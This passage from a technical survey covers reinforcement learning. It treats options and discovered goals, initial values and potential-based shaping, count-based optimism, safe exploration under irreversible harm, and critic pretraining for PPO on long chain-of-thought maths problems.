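Now suppose the direct path takes 8 steps and the third, fourth and fifth cross the field. The penalties come to 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ = 2.91, so the direct option gives the start state a value of −2.91 + 0.923 × 0.951 = −2.03. The planner has better choices, so it will not use this option from the start state.

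In the experiment, adding the roundabout option made planning much faster than with single moves alone. Adding the shortest-path option made it slower, possibly because the planner had to evaluate five choices in every state instead of four, and the fifth was rarely any good. Planning found the best route in all three cases, so the option that ignored reward wasted computation but did not make the final behaviour worse.

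The models came from 50,000 steps of random movement, although about 20,000 were enough for nearly optimal planning.

The result depends on the size of the bonus. When Sutton and colleagues raised the bonus weight to 10, the option's behaviour was somewhere between the two routes. At 100, the option took the shortest path through the field, even though it was still counting every penalty. The supposed 8-step path shows how this can happen:

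| Bonus weight | Value of going around | Value of going through | Better route for the subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −1.98 | Around |
| 10 | 8.95 | 6.41 | Around |
| 100 | 89.5 | 90.3 | Through |

Arriving four steps sooner adds about 0.037 times the bonus weight, which outweighs the penalties once the weight exceeds about 79. A bonus can also be too small to be useful. With a weight of 0.1, planning was fastest at first but slower in the long run.

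### A larger, less predictable world

Sutton and colleagues next used four rooms connected by four hallways. A move went in the intended direction only two-thirds of the time, and otherwise in one of the other three directions. They compared four ways of producing options, and gave the planner learned models of each:

| Kind of option | How the agent gets it | Planning speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-respecting | Reach a hallway while counting the original reward | Fastest |
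| Shortest-path | Reach a hallway in as few steps as possible | Second |
| Eigenoptions | Follow large-scale patterns in how the states connect, ignoring reward | Third |
| Option-critic | Adjust randomly initialised options to earn more reward on the main task, with no subtasks | Slowest |

The option-critic result shows that taking the reward into account isn't enough to make an option useful for planning. The option-critic agent reached the goal reliably but had learned accurate values only along its usual routes, while the planner also updated states elsewhere. Without separate stopping values, the agent also rarely learned four distinct options.

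A planner with only single moves started more slowly than one with eigenoptions but finished slightly ahead of all the others. Sutton and colleagues doubt that this lead is significant, because they measured progress by the estimated value of the start state, and many of the estimates ended above the highest possible value.

In both worlds, the researchers chose the hallways as goals and set the bonus weights by hand. They also ran the steps one after another and gave the agent a separate feature for every cell. The experiments therefore did not test whether many options can learn off-policy from shared features without diverging.

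### Finding goals when reward is rare

An agent that starts with zero weights and has never received a reward has no high past weights to use as bonuses. Two papers from 2026 therefore look for goals in the agent's observations and train the options without the external reward.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that learns features that change slowly as it moves. For example, as a robot moves through a house, the room it is in changes less often than its exact position. Slow features therefore tend to distinguish regions with few connections between them, and an option that changes such a feature can take the agent from one region to another.

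Wayfarer learns five of these features and two options for each, one rewarded for raising the feature and the other for lowering it. If a feature rises from 0.2 to 0.5 over three steps, the first option earns 0.3 and the second −0.3. As with Ng, Harada and Russell's rewards for changes in value, the agent gains nothing by staying where it is.

Some slow features are outside the agent's control. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, one version of the agent learned a feature that followed the two slowest cars. An option could then earn reward for traffic it could not influence. Lintunen and Machado prevented this by also training the features to help predict the agent's own actions. The slowest feature then followed the player's position.

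A separate network uses the game score to learn the value of each of the 18 basic actions and 10 options. When the agent chooses an option, the option controls the game for five steps on average. The agent trains everything together on one stream of experience.

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games known for being hard to explore or for delaying reward, with five runs of 200 million frames per game. Rainbow and IQN are similar agents without options, and DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains on imagined experience. These are median scores for six of the games:

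| Game | Wayfarer | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5,108 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 40,468 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,625 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Pitfall! | −2.5 | 0 | −41 | −0.1 | 6,464 |
| Beam Rider | 5,168 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 16,927 |
| Skiing | −29,730 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −4,337 |

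Over all ten games, Wayfarer did better than Rainbow and IQN and about as well as DreamerV3. The Rainbow and IQN scores come from earlier runs with different game settings, which may have favoured those agents. In Skiing, both Wayfarer and DreamerV3 did much worse than random play, which scores about −17,098.

Lintunen and Machado measured how much the options contributed by removing them and training for 100 million frames, with three runs per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the median score with options was 2.51 times the median without them. The mean was only 1.21 times as high, so the benefit varied a lot between games. Another version used options only to explore and did not learn their values from the game score. It was competitive in the games that are hardest to explore but did worse overall. Learning the options' values from external reward therefore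 seems to help even when the options themselves do not use it.

Some of the options were surprisingly capable. In Private Eye, a single option could lead the player's detective to a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach with basic actions. The agent learned this option within the first 6% of training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent could use options learned in the first room to climb down ladders and avoid deadly skulls in rooms it had not visited before.

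*Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) defines a goal by the few features that made a state interesting. Many methods instead use an entire state as the goal, so an option for picking up a cup might succeed only if every other object on the table is in its original place. The agent would then need a new option for each arrangement of the table.

The agent estimates how novel each state is. When the novelty rises more than one standard deviation above its running average, the agent compares that state with less novel ones from the same period. Suppose it has just picked up a key and the new state has a novelty of 0.9. Replacing the key in the image with what was there before lowers the novelty to 0.3, while replacing a door lowers it only to 0.85. If the threshold for the drop is 0.1, the agent keeps the key and discards the door. The new goal is to have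 the key again, whatever the door looks like, and the option earns a reward of 1 whenever it succeeds.

This substitution works when features contribute to novelty independently. For Montezuma's Revenge, which is visually more complex, Bagaria and colleagues used a pretrained model to divide the image into objects and another method to estimate how much each object contributed to novelty. So the agent didn't learn all of its features from scratch.

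Bagaria and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, with five runs for each. In all three, it achieved better final performance than two agents without options and one whose goals had to match the whole image. In a separate test on Montezuma's Revenge, they gave two agents the same fixed set of novel states to use as goals. The agent that matched only the relevant features scored about 1,100, and the one that matched the whole image scored 0. Some of the discovered goals were useless because they depended on things the agent couldn't control, such as moving enemies.

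Neither paper's options count the external reward while they run. In Wayfarer, the score affects which option the agent starts, but the option's policy ignores any points lost before it stops. Bagaria and colleagues' agent can consider the reward earned on the way to a goal when choosing that goal, but they gave this reward a weight of zero in two of the three tasks, which did no harm because those tasks gave no reward before the end. A physical robot would be more at risk. The delivery robot's first fall on the icy bridge would be highly novel, so falling could become one of its goals, and the option would earn a reward of 1 for each fall regardless of the external loss of 100.

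### Predictions the agent doesn't pursue

An agent can also define value functions that it predicts but never tries to maximise. In Kearney and colleagues' experiments, the agent used such predictions as extra inputs. In *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019), the predictions were instead training tasks, and learning to make them shaped the features that the policy used for the main task.

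Veeriah and colleagues call a cumulant and its discount factor a "question" and the learned prediction its "answer". One network, with weights θ, computes the features, the policy and the answers. A second network, with weights η, produces the questions. It computes each cumulant from observations made after the prediction, so the agent has to wait a few steps before it can learn from them. The agent needs the question network only for training, not for choosing actions.

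Learning takes place in two loops. In the inner loop, the agent keeps the questions fixed and updates θ several times on new experience:

θ ← θ − α′ ∇(main-task loss + answer loss)

It then works out how a small change in the questions would have affected the main-task loss over all of those updates, and adjusts them once:

η ← η − α ∇(sum of the main-task losses)

where the second gradient is with respect to η. The questions affect this sum indirectly, because they determine what the answers must predict, and learning the answers changes the features. If predicting whether a door will open gives the agent features that help it earn reward, the update moves the questions further in that direction. Veeriah and colleagues call this a meta-gradient, because it passes through the learning process itself.

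In a small grid world where the agent had to collect two objects in order, the features were useless for the task when the gradient was calculated over only one or two inner updates. Using 25 updates worked better than using 50, perhaps because the longer calculation was noisier. Two questions were too few to produce good features, and 128 made learning slower. The other experiments used 128 questions and 10 inner updates.

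In the strictest test, the agent learned its features only by learning to answer questions, while the main task trained the policy and value estimates that used those features. The agent still learned optimal policies in two small worlds. In Atari games, it reached scores comparable to those of IMPALA, a strong actor–critic agent, but took longer. Features trained on hand-designed questions led to almost no learning in the Atari games shown.

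Veeriah and colleagues then let both the main task and the questions train the features, as is more usual. They looked closely at the ten games, out of 57, in which a hand-designed set of questions about pixel changes had helped most. Compared with IMPALA, the discovered questions brought large gains in six of these games, small gains in two and losses in two. No set of questions improved results in all 57 games. Each result is an average of three runs.

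A bad question is less dangerous than a bad goal because the agent has no option for making the question's cumulant large. The questions in these experiments were also all about the current policy, which avoids the instability of off-policy learning. A bad question can still waste computation or make the features worse. The method also selects questions using only the main-task loss, so it doesn't favor questions about dangers that don't affect reward.

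### Harms that the reward leaves out

Respecting the reward prevents a goal the agent has invented from overriding a penalty the designers specified, but it can't prevent harms they didn't penalise. Suppose the field in the two-room world is a flowerbed, and nobody thought to penalise walking on it. With a bonus weight of 1, the direct path is now worth 0.99⁷, or 0.932, compared with 0.895 for going around. The reward-respecting option therefore goes through the flowers, just as the shortest-path option does.

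A small penalty wouldn't change this. At 0.01 per step in the flowerbed, the direct path is still worth about 0.903. The option goes around only if the penalty exceeds about 0.013 per step, or about 1.26 if the bonus weight is 100. Designers who want an option to avoid something therefore need to know roughly how large the option's bonus might become, even though the agent sets that bonus.

Planning provides a second check, but it depends on the same reward. In the original task, the planner could reject the direct option because its model predicted the penalties. If the reward doesn't count the flowers, the model predicts no penalties for them. The planner then prefers the direct option because it gives the start a value of 0.878, compared with 0.843 for the roundabout option.

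Errors in the value estimates can make a bonus too large. An agent that set its bonus weight from a temporary peak in its value estimates, like those in van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari experiments, could learn an option that incurs almost any penalty to reach its goal sooner. The usual limit on estimates, 100 here, would be too loose, because the option already crossed the field at a bonus weight of 100. A limit of 1 would be better for this task, because the agent can collect the reward only once.

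Counting the reward also doesn't make learning safe. As in the cliff example, the agent in the two-room world kept incurring the penalty while it learned.

Even so, reward-respecting subtasks are practical for an agent that may invent hundreds of goals, because the designers can specify a penalty once, in the external reward, and it will apply to every option the agent learns later. A large enough bonus can still outweigh the penalty.

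## Choosing initial values when there is no earlier training

An agent has to start each value function it builds from some initial estimates. If it has trained on a similar task, it can start from what it learned there. Without earlier training, the simplest choice is to give every estimate the same value, and that value can determine which actions the agent ever tries.

### One choice, three starting values

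Suppose a delivery robot chooses one of three routes each morning. The road pays 1, the park pays 2, and a frozen pond pays −100 because the robot falls through the ice and needs repairs. The robot doesn't know these rewards. It is greedy, meaning that it always takes the route with the highest estimate. If estimates are tied, it prefers the road to the park and the park to the pond. Each trip is a complete task, so with a step size of 0.5 it moves the estimate for that route halfway to the reward:

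Q ← Q + 0.5 (R − Q)

| Morning | Starting at 10 | Starting at 1.5 | Starting at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road, 10 → 5.5 | Road, 1.5 → 1.25 | Road, 0 → 0.5 |
| 2 | Park, 10 → 6 | Park, 1.5 → 1.75 | Road, 0.5 → 0.75 |
| 3 | Pond, 10 → −45 | Park, 1.75 → 1.88 | Road, 0.75 → 0.88 |
| 4 | Park, 6 → 4 | Park, 1.88 → 1.94 | Road, 0.88 → 0.94 |
| In the long run | Park | Park | Road |

Starting at 10 is optimistic, so each route turns out worse than the robot's estimate, and the robot moves on to one it hasn't tried. By the third morning it has tried all three and incurred the loss. It then switches between the road and the park for a while, and from the twelfth morning it takes only the park.

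Starting at 0 is pessimistic about the road and the park. The road turns out better than expected, so its estimate rises above the others and the robot keeps taking it forever. The robot therefore avoids the hazard but also never finds the better route.

An initial value of 1.5 is roughly neutral between the two good routes, and it works perfectly here, though partly by luck. If the robot had broken a tie in favor of the pond instead of the park, it would have fallen through the ice on the second morning.

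Zero is also well above the pond's true value of −100. If ties had been broken in the pond's favor, even the robot that started at 0 would have gone there on the first morning. A low initial estimate keeps a greedy agent away from untried actions only after it has found an action that it values above that estimate.

If repairs make the robot as good as new, the optimistic robot, which started at 10, earns 1 more per day in the long run than the one that started at 0 and catches up with it after 106 mornings. If the fall destroys the optimistic robot, it never catches up.

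Initial estimates that are too high can make an agent repeat a harmful action. If the estimates start at 1,000, one fall lowers the pond's estimate only to 450, and the robot falls four times in the first 14 mornings. *ReversedQ* (2026) reports a related problem in an algorithm for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The algorithm starts its estimates at twice the largest possible total reward because a proof requires it, for example at 40 when at most 20 is available. Halving these initial estimates had a big effect on learning.

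### Why zero can be either optimistic or pessimistic

If every reward is between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the true values lie between 0 and 10, so zero is the most pessimistic sensible initial value. If every reward is between −1 and 0, the true values lie between −10 and 0, so zero is optimistic. Designers can describe the same maze with a reward of 1 at the exit or −1 for every step. The shortest route is best in both cases, but an agent whose initial values are zero will explore much more systematically in the second.

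The same thing happens with the three routes. Subtracting 3 from each payment gives −2, −1 and −103. The park is still the best route, but a robot whose estimates start at 0 now tries all three routes in the first three mornings.

*Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) points out that neural networks usually start with estimates around zero. A designer who uses a standard network with non-negative rewards has therefore chosen a pessimistic start, perhaps without noticing.

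Setting an optimistic start directly requires some idea of how large the rewards are. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by changing the rewards so that zero becomes optimistic in any task. Their agent divides each reward by the size of the first non-zero reward it receives, then subtracts a little:

new reward = r / |first non-zero reward| − (1 − γ)

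With γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.1 on every step. Over an endless task, the discounted losses add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so every true value falls by 1. Starting the estimates at zero then has the same effect as expecting one reward the size of the first non-zero reward. The agent doesn't need to know that size in advance, because it has nothing to divide until that reward arrives.

In a task that can end, the constant loss would give the agent a reason to finish quickly, even by failing. Machado and colleagues therefore add a final penalty for the steps the agent skipped. If ten steps remained, the penalty would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

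The method was tested on two Atari games with a linear version of Sarsa, and the results were averaged over 30 runs. In Freeway, where random moves rarely get the player across the road, optimism sped up learning. In Private Eye, it made the agent more reckless and much slower to learn that certain situations were bad. Small step sizes slow this learning further. With a step size of 0.01, one of the two tested, the delivery robot with an initial estimate of 10 would fall through the ice eight times before the pond's estimate dropped below the park's true value.

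### How initial values relate to shaping rewards

A shaping reward is an extra reward meant to speed up learning. In the best-known form, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives the discounted change in potential at every step:

F = γΦ(S′) − Φ(S)

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent can get the same effect by adding Φ to its initial values. The proof compares two Q-learning agents that have the same experiences. One starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the ordinary reward. Let D and D′ be the total changes that learning has made to their estimates so far. For a step from S to S′, the errors are:

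with shaping: δ = R + γΦ(S′) − Φ(S) + γ max [Q₀(S′, a′) + D(S′, a′)] − Q₀(S, A) − D(S, A)

with raised initial values: δ′ = R + γ max [Q₀(S′, a′) + Φ(S′) + D′(S′, a′)] − Q₀(S, A) − Φ(S) − D′(S, A)

Each maximum is over the next action a′. Since Φ(S′) is the same for every action, we can move it outside the maximum. If D and D′ are equal before this step, the two errors are identical, so D and D′ remain equal after the update. Both are zero before learning begins, so by induction they are always equal.

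The two agents' estimates therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. An agent that chooses using only the differences between its estimates for the actions in a state will behave the same way in both cases. This includes greedy agents and those that usually choose greedily but sometimes choose at random. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods.

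We can check this with the delivery robot. Suppose the morning state has a potential of 10 and the end of the trip has a potential of 0, so shaping subtracts 10 from every reward. A robot whose estimates start at 0 then receives rewards of −9, −8 and −110. After three mornings, its estimates are −4.5, −4 and −55, each 10 lower than those of the robot that started at 10.

### What experience can correct

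Potential-based shaping can't change which policy is best, because the added rewards cancel along any path:

γΦ(S₁) − Φ(S₀) + γ[γΦ(S₂) − Φ(S₁)] + … = −Φ(S₀)

Adding a potential subtracts the same amount from every policy's return from a given starting state, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. Wiewiora showed that setting an initial value for each state is equivalent to adding a potential, so an agent that chooses these values itself has no more influence over the goal than a designer who adds a potential.

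Adding an arbitrary reward can change which behaviour is best. If the robot gives itself an extra 2 for taking the road, the road is worth 3 and the park 2, so the robot settles on the road. Suppose instead that the robot is two steps from a loading dock, where a delivery earns a reward of 3 and ends the task, and that it gets a bonus of 1 for every step towards the dock. With γ = 0.9, delivering is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Stepping forwards and backwards forever is worth more, 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, so the robot never delivers. A potential-based reward would take the bonus back whenever the robot moved away.

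Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace several well-known shaping failures to added rewards that don't come from a potential. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any such reward may make a worse policy look best.

When an agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, Q-learning reaches the optimal values from any initial estimates under certain conditions. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) list the usual ones in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*: rewards stay within bounds, the step size and the amount of exploration shrink to zero, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

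That last condition is dangerous if one of the routes crosses a frozen pond. Suppose the robot has learned that the park is best but picks a route at random one morning in ten. On average it earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 − 100)/3, or about −1.4 a day, which is worse than always taking the road. As in the cliff example, a guarantee about what the agent eventually learns doesn't limit the harm that happens while it learns.

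The guarantee also sets no limit on how long learning takes. Wiewiora notes that if the estimates start too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start optimistically high and the environment is predictable, the time grows only polynomially. For example, in Deep Sea, a common test of exploration, the agent has to choose "right" N times in a row to reach the reward, so an agent that moves at random succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ per attempt. That is about one attempt in a thousand at N = 10 and one in a thousand trillion at N = 50.

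### Matching the start to the shaping

Even a perfect potential can fail if the initial values don't suit it. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a 2022 result by Dann and colleagues about agents that sometimes move at random. How fast these agents learn depends on how optimistic their initial values are compared with the potential, and shaping has no direct effect.

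Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the problem in a 25-by-25 grid. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward only for reaching the opposite corner. They first used the true optimal value of each state as its potential. Every correct move then scores 0 and every wrong move scores less, so the agent only has to find the moves that score 0.

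Agents with initial value estimates of −1 or 1 still hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. From −1, even a wrong move can look better than expected, so the agent repeats it. From 1, every move turns out worse than expected, so the agent keeps trying all of them. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly, although their performance took a while to settle. A slightly pessimistic start, between the score of a correct move and that of a wrong one, removed this delay. The start of 1.5 worked for the delivery robot for the same reason, as it lay between the values of the best route and the next best. An agent without earlier training usually can't know where that gap is.

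The first update in a state raises an estimate only if the new target, R + F + γQ₀, is higher than the starting value Q₀, which means that

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

With γ = 0.95 the threshold is 0.05 for a start of 1 and −0.05 for a start of −1. A helpful move with a total reward of 0.03 will therefore look bad from a start of 1, while a harmful move with a total of −0.03 will look good from a start of −1. Instead of changing the start, Müller and Kudenko add a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every state except final ones. This raises the reward for ordinary moves by b, and the right choice of b cancels the effect of the start:

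b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − (usual reward per step)

The experiments tested initial values of −1, 0 and 1 with a potential based on distance to the goal. When the agent received a reward only at the goal, it learned the best route within 250,000 steps if b matched the initial value, but not otherwise.

The method was less reliable when every step gave a reward of -1. For an initial value of 0, the matching b is 1, which lowers the potential of ordinary states by 1/0.05 = 20. Final states must keep a potential of 0, so the shift adds 20 to the reward for entering any of them. The cell an agent was in when an episode reached its 250-step limit also counted as a final state, and some agents kept returning to a cell where they had once run out of time. In theory they would eventually have found the goal, because the best policy hadn't changed, but they didn't find it before training ended.

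Müller and Kudenko also tried the shift with deep Q-learning, where initial values vary with the network's random weights. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and every step gives a reward of −1, the agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 worked best. In Cart Pole, where every step gives a reward of 1, any positive shift kept the agent from learning to balance the pole.

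### Potentials that change during learning

An agent could also update its potential as it learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this still leaves the best policy unchanged, provided the agent uses the potential that each state had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(S′, t′) − Φ(S, t)

where t and t′ are the two arrival times. The terms cancel along a path as before, even if the potential never settles.

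No choice of initial values has the same effect as a changing potential, because initial values are set before the changes happen. Suppose the potential of the next state has risen by 4 since the start, with a step size of 0.5 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The update then differs by 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 from the one an agent with fixed initial values would make. This difference affects only the value of the action the agent has just taken, so it can change which action looks best. For a single agent that keeps exploring, this changes only which actions it tries while learning.

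*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own current value estimates, multiplied by a constant η, as the potential. The agent is rewarded only for changes in value, unlike the agent in Marklund and colleagues' model that rewarded itself for being in valuable states.

The method provably converges when the action values are stored in a table and η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99, the upper limit is about 0.005. The estimates it converges to are lower than the true action values by the same amount for every action in a state, so the best action is unchanged.

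In tests with deep Q-learning on 40 Atari games, the best value of η overall was about 2, roughly 400 times the largest value the proof covers. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6. A designer who needs the guarantee would have to use a much smaller η and accept a much weaker effect.

### Why optimism fades in neural networks

In a table, an action keeps its initial value until the agent tries it. A neural network shares weights across states, so learning about familiar states also changes the estimates for new ones.

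Suppose each state's estimate is the sum of a shared weight, which starts at 10, and a weight of its own, which starts at 0. The agent learns about nine states whose true value is 1. Each update changes the shared weight and the state's own weight by the same amount, so the shared weight's total change equals the sum of the changes to the nine other weights. By the time the nine estimates are correct, the shared weight has fallen to 1.9. A tenth state that the agent has never visited now has an estimate of 1.9 too, because its own weight is still 0. If its true value is 5, its estimate has gone from optimistic to pessimistic without a single visit. If the agent had learned about 99 such states instead of nine, the estimate for a new one would be 1.09.

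Real networks are less predictable. Rashid and colleagues initialized ten small networks to give high outputs, then trained them on the same few points. Away from those points, the networks' outputs differed widely.

Rashid and colleagues' algorithm, OPIQ, therefore keeps its optimism outside the network. It counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, N(s, a), and adds a bonus that shrinks as the count rises:

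Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)ᴹ

C sets the size of the bonus and M sets how fast it fades. If rewards are at most 1, choosing C = 1/(1 − γ) makes the agent value every untried action at least as highly as the best return it could produce. In the example with shared weights, the new state's estimate can fall to 1.9, but its count is still zero, so with C = 10 the agent values the untried actions there at 11.9.

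With C = 10, M = 1 and estimates that start at 0, the delivery robot would have Q⁺ values of 5.5, 6 and −45 after three mornings. Estimates that start at 10 give the same values, and the robot would still fall through the ice.

OPIQ uses the bonus both when the agent chooses an action and when it bootstraps. When the agent chooses an action, the bonus makes it try actions it hasn't tried in its current state. When the agent bootstraps, the bonus raises the value of earlier states, which encourages the agent to return to states with untried actions.

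Many other methods add a bonus to the reward instead, such as 1/√N. The agent receives this bonus only after it acts, so the bonus can't make an untried action attractive. If the delivery robot started at 0 and used such a bonus, its first trip would earn a reward of 1 plus a bonus of 1, raising the road's estimate to 1. The park and the pond would still be at 0, so the robot would favor the road even more strongly. OPIQ also uses such a bonus, but doesn't rely on it alone.

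Rashid and colleagues prove that when OPIQ stores its estimates in a table and M is at least 1, its regret (the reward it loses compared with the best policy) grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Without the bonus in the choice of action, regret can grow in proportion to the number of steps, even in simple environments.

In a maze that rewarded only reaching the goal, OPIQ found the goal and none of the rival methods did. Giving the network a high initial output made very little difference there, although it had helped a lot in a simpler task. With a quarter of the usual training time, OPIQ also reliably explored 12 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, more than any rival.

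The counts also have a weakness, because they depend on how the agent describes states. If its features don't distinguish an icy bridge from a clear one, the agent would count visits to both together and treat the icy bridge as familiar after crossing only the clear one.

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) get a similar effect without counting in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They create several random, fixed networks and train another network to predict each one by temporal-difference learning. The predictions are poor where the agent has little experience, and the largest prediction error serves as the bonus. In a version of Deep Sea without rewards, only this method visited all 1,275 states of a 50-by-50 grid. On six Atari games, with three runs each, it did about as well as existing methods or better. Wahab and colleagues know of no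 proof that the bonus eventually disappears, although it did in all their experiments.

Wahab and colleagues also found that a random start can be biased. In River Swim, where the agent has to swim upstream for a large reward, randomly initialised networks often gave higher values to larger inputs, which happened to favour the correct direction. The researchers reversed the input so that this wouldn't make some of the algorithms look better than they were.

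### When the agent can't recover

Optimistic initial values work well only if the agent can make up for early mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which it can't. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes them, so no choice of initial values can reliably favor the better one. Optimistic values make the agent try one of the two actions, and pessimistic values make it avoid both if it has an alternative.

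Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can always choose either to do nothing, for a reward of 0, or to act, for a reward of at most 1 but with no limit on the loss. They assume that acting is beneficial in familiar situations and that its reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough.

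Caution also has limits. Suppose an agent will face 1,000 situations, all very unfamiliar, and acting is equally likely to give a reward of 1 every time or −999 every time. If the agent never acts, it misses a total reward of 1,000 half the time, an average loss of 500. If it acts even once, it loses 999 half the time, which is almost as bad. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of dilemma.

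When at least some situations are familiar, the algorithm acts only in situations that are close enough to familiar ones and where the evidence so far doesn't show harm. Its average loss per step then shrinks to zero. The number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe a situation, so the method suits agents with only a few inputs.

Plaut and colleagues would instead let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states. The mentor could send the delivery robot to the park on the first morning, so the robot would never need to try the pond. They prove that the agent's average reward can approach the mentor's while the agent asks less and less often, provided it can apply what it learns to similar states.

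An untried action's initial value should therefore depend on the worst that the action could do. If the agent can recover from it and will act for long enough to make up the lost reward, the estimate should start at or slightly above the highest value that the rewards allow. When a neural network estimates the values, a count-based bonus can keep the estimate that high. If the agent might not recover, the estimate should start below the value of an action known to be safe, and the agent shouldn't choose the untried action at random. The agent should raise the estimate only on evidence from a mentor or from very similar situations.

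An agent can apply this rule to each action separately. If the delivery robot started with estimates of 10 for the road and the park and −200 for the pond, it would soon settle on the park and never fall through the ice. But someone has to tell it that the pond is dangerous, or stop it from going there regardless of its estimates.

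## Starting from value estimates learned earlier

An agent that has trained before can start with learned value estimates instead of a constant. It can copy its critic from an existing model or train one on records of past behaviour. Such a critic already assigns higher values to some situations than others, but it may have learned to predict something slightly different from what the agent now needs. In one set of experiments, a copied critic worked much worse than a simple average.

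### How a copied critic shortens answers

Language models are the clearest example. When developers train one on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The only reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer. The critic has to estimate that reward from every state.

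Developers have often started the critic as a copy of a reward model, a network that scores finished answers. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this made PPO fail on problems that need a long chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer. As soon as training began, the answers became much shorter and the test scores fell. The checking program didn't give short answers higher scores, so the researchers looked at the critic. A reward model learns to score only complete answers, and it tends to score unfinished text lower the more of it is missing. As a critic, it therefore gives lower values near the start of an answer than later on, even when the chance of success hasn't changed.

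PPO uses these values to calculate an advantage for each token, and makes tokens with positive advantages more likely. The advantage adds up the temporal-difference errors from that token onwards, giving less weight to later ones:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The weight λ is usually 0.95, and the discount factor is 1.

Suppose a model solves a problem half the time if it reasons for 1,000 tokens, but only a fifth of the time if it stops after 100. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model nearly always reasons in full, so the true value is about 0.5 throughout. The copied critic instead rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, by 0.0005 per token, and gives 0.05 at token 100. The average advantages at that point are:

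| Critic | Continuing to reason | Stopping to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| Copied from a reward model | 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01 | 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 |

The 20 is the sum 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … . The final reward adds almost nothing to the estimated value of continuing, because it is 900 tokens away and 0.95⁹⁰⁰ is practically zero. With the copied critic, the estimated value of stopping early is 15 times that of continuing.

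Setting λ to 1 would remove this bias, since continuing would then have an average advantage of 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. However, each token's advantage would also depend on all the random events after it, which would make learning noisier.

### Training the critic before the policy

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to train the critic separately first:

1. Keep the policy fixed and let it generate answers.
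2. Train the critic to predict, from every token, the final reward that the answer received. These targets are full returns, so the critic doesn't bootstrap from its own faulty estimates.
3. When the critic's error is low, save the critic and start training the policy with it.

The error fell quickly at first, as the estimates moved into the right range. It then fell more slowly, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as the critic learning which tokens help. During the main training, the critic keeps learning from full returns (λ = 1), while the policy uses a λ slightly below 1.

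They tested this on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The scores are the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt:

| Method | AIME score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a critic copied from a reward model | 5.6 |
| Pretrained critic, λ = 1 for both critic and policy | 29.4 |
| GRPO, which has no critic | 35.8 |
| Pretrained critic, λ = 1 for the critic and 0.99 for the policy | 41.9 |

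GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same problem. Using that average worked far better than using the copied critic, but not as well as using the pretrained one. More pretraining wasn't always better. After 100 steps of main training, the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The critic may have begun to overfit by 150 steps.

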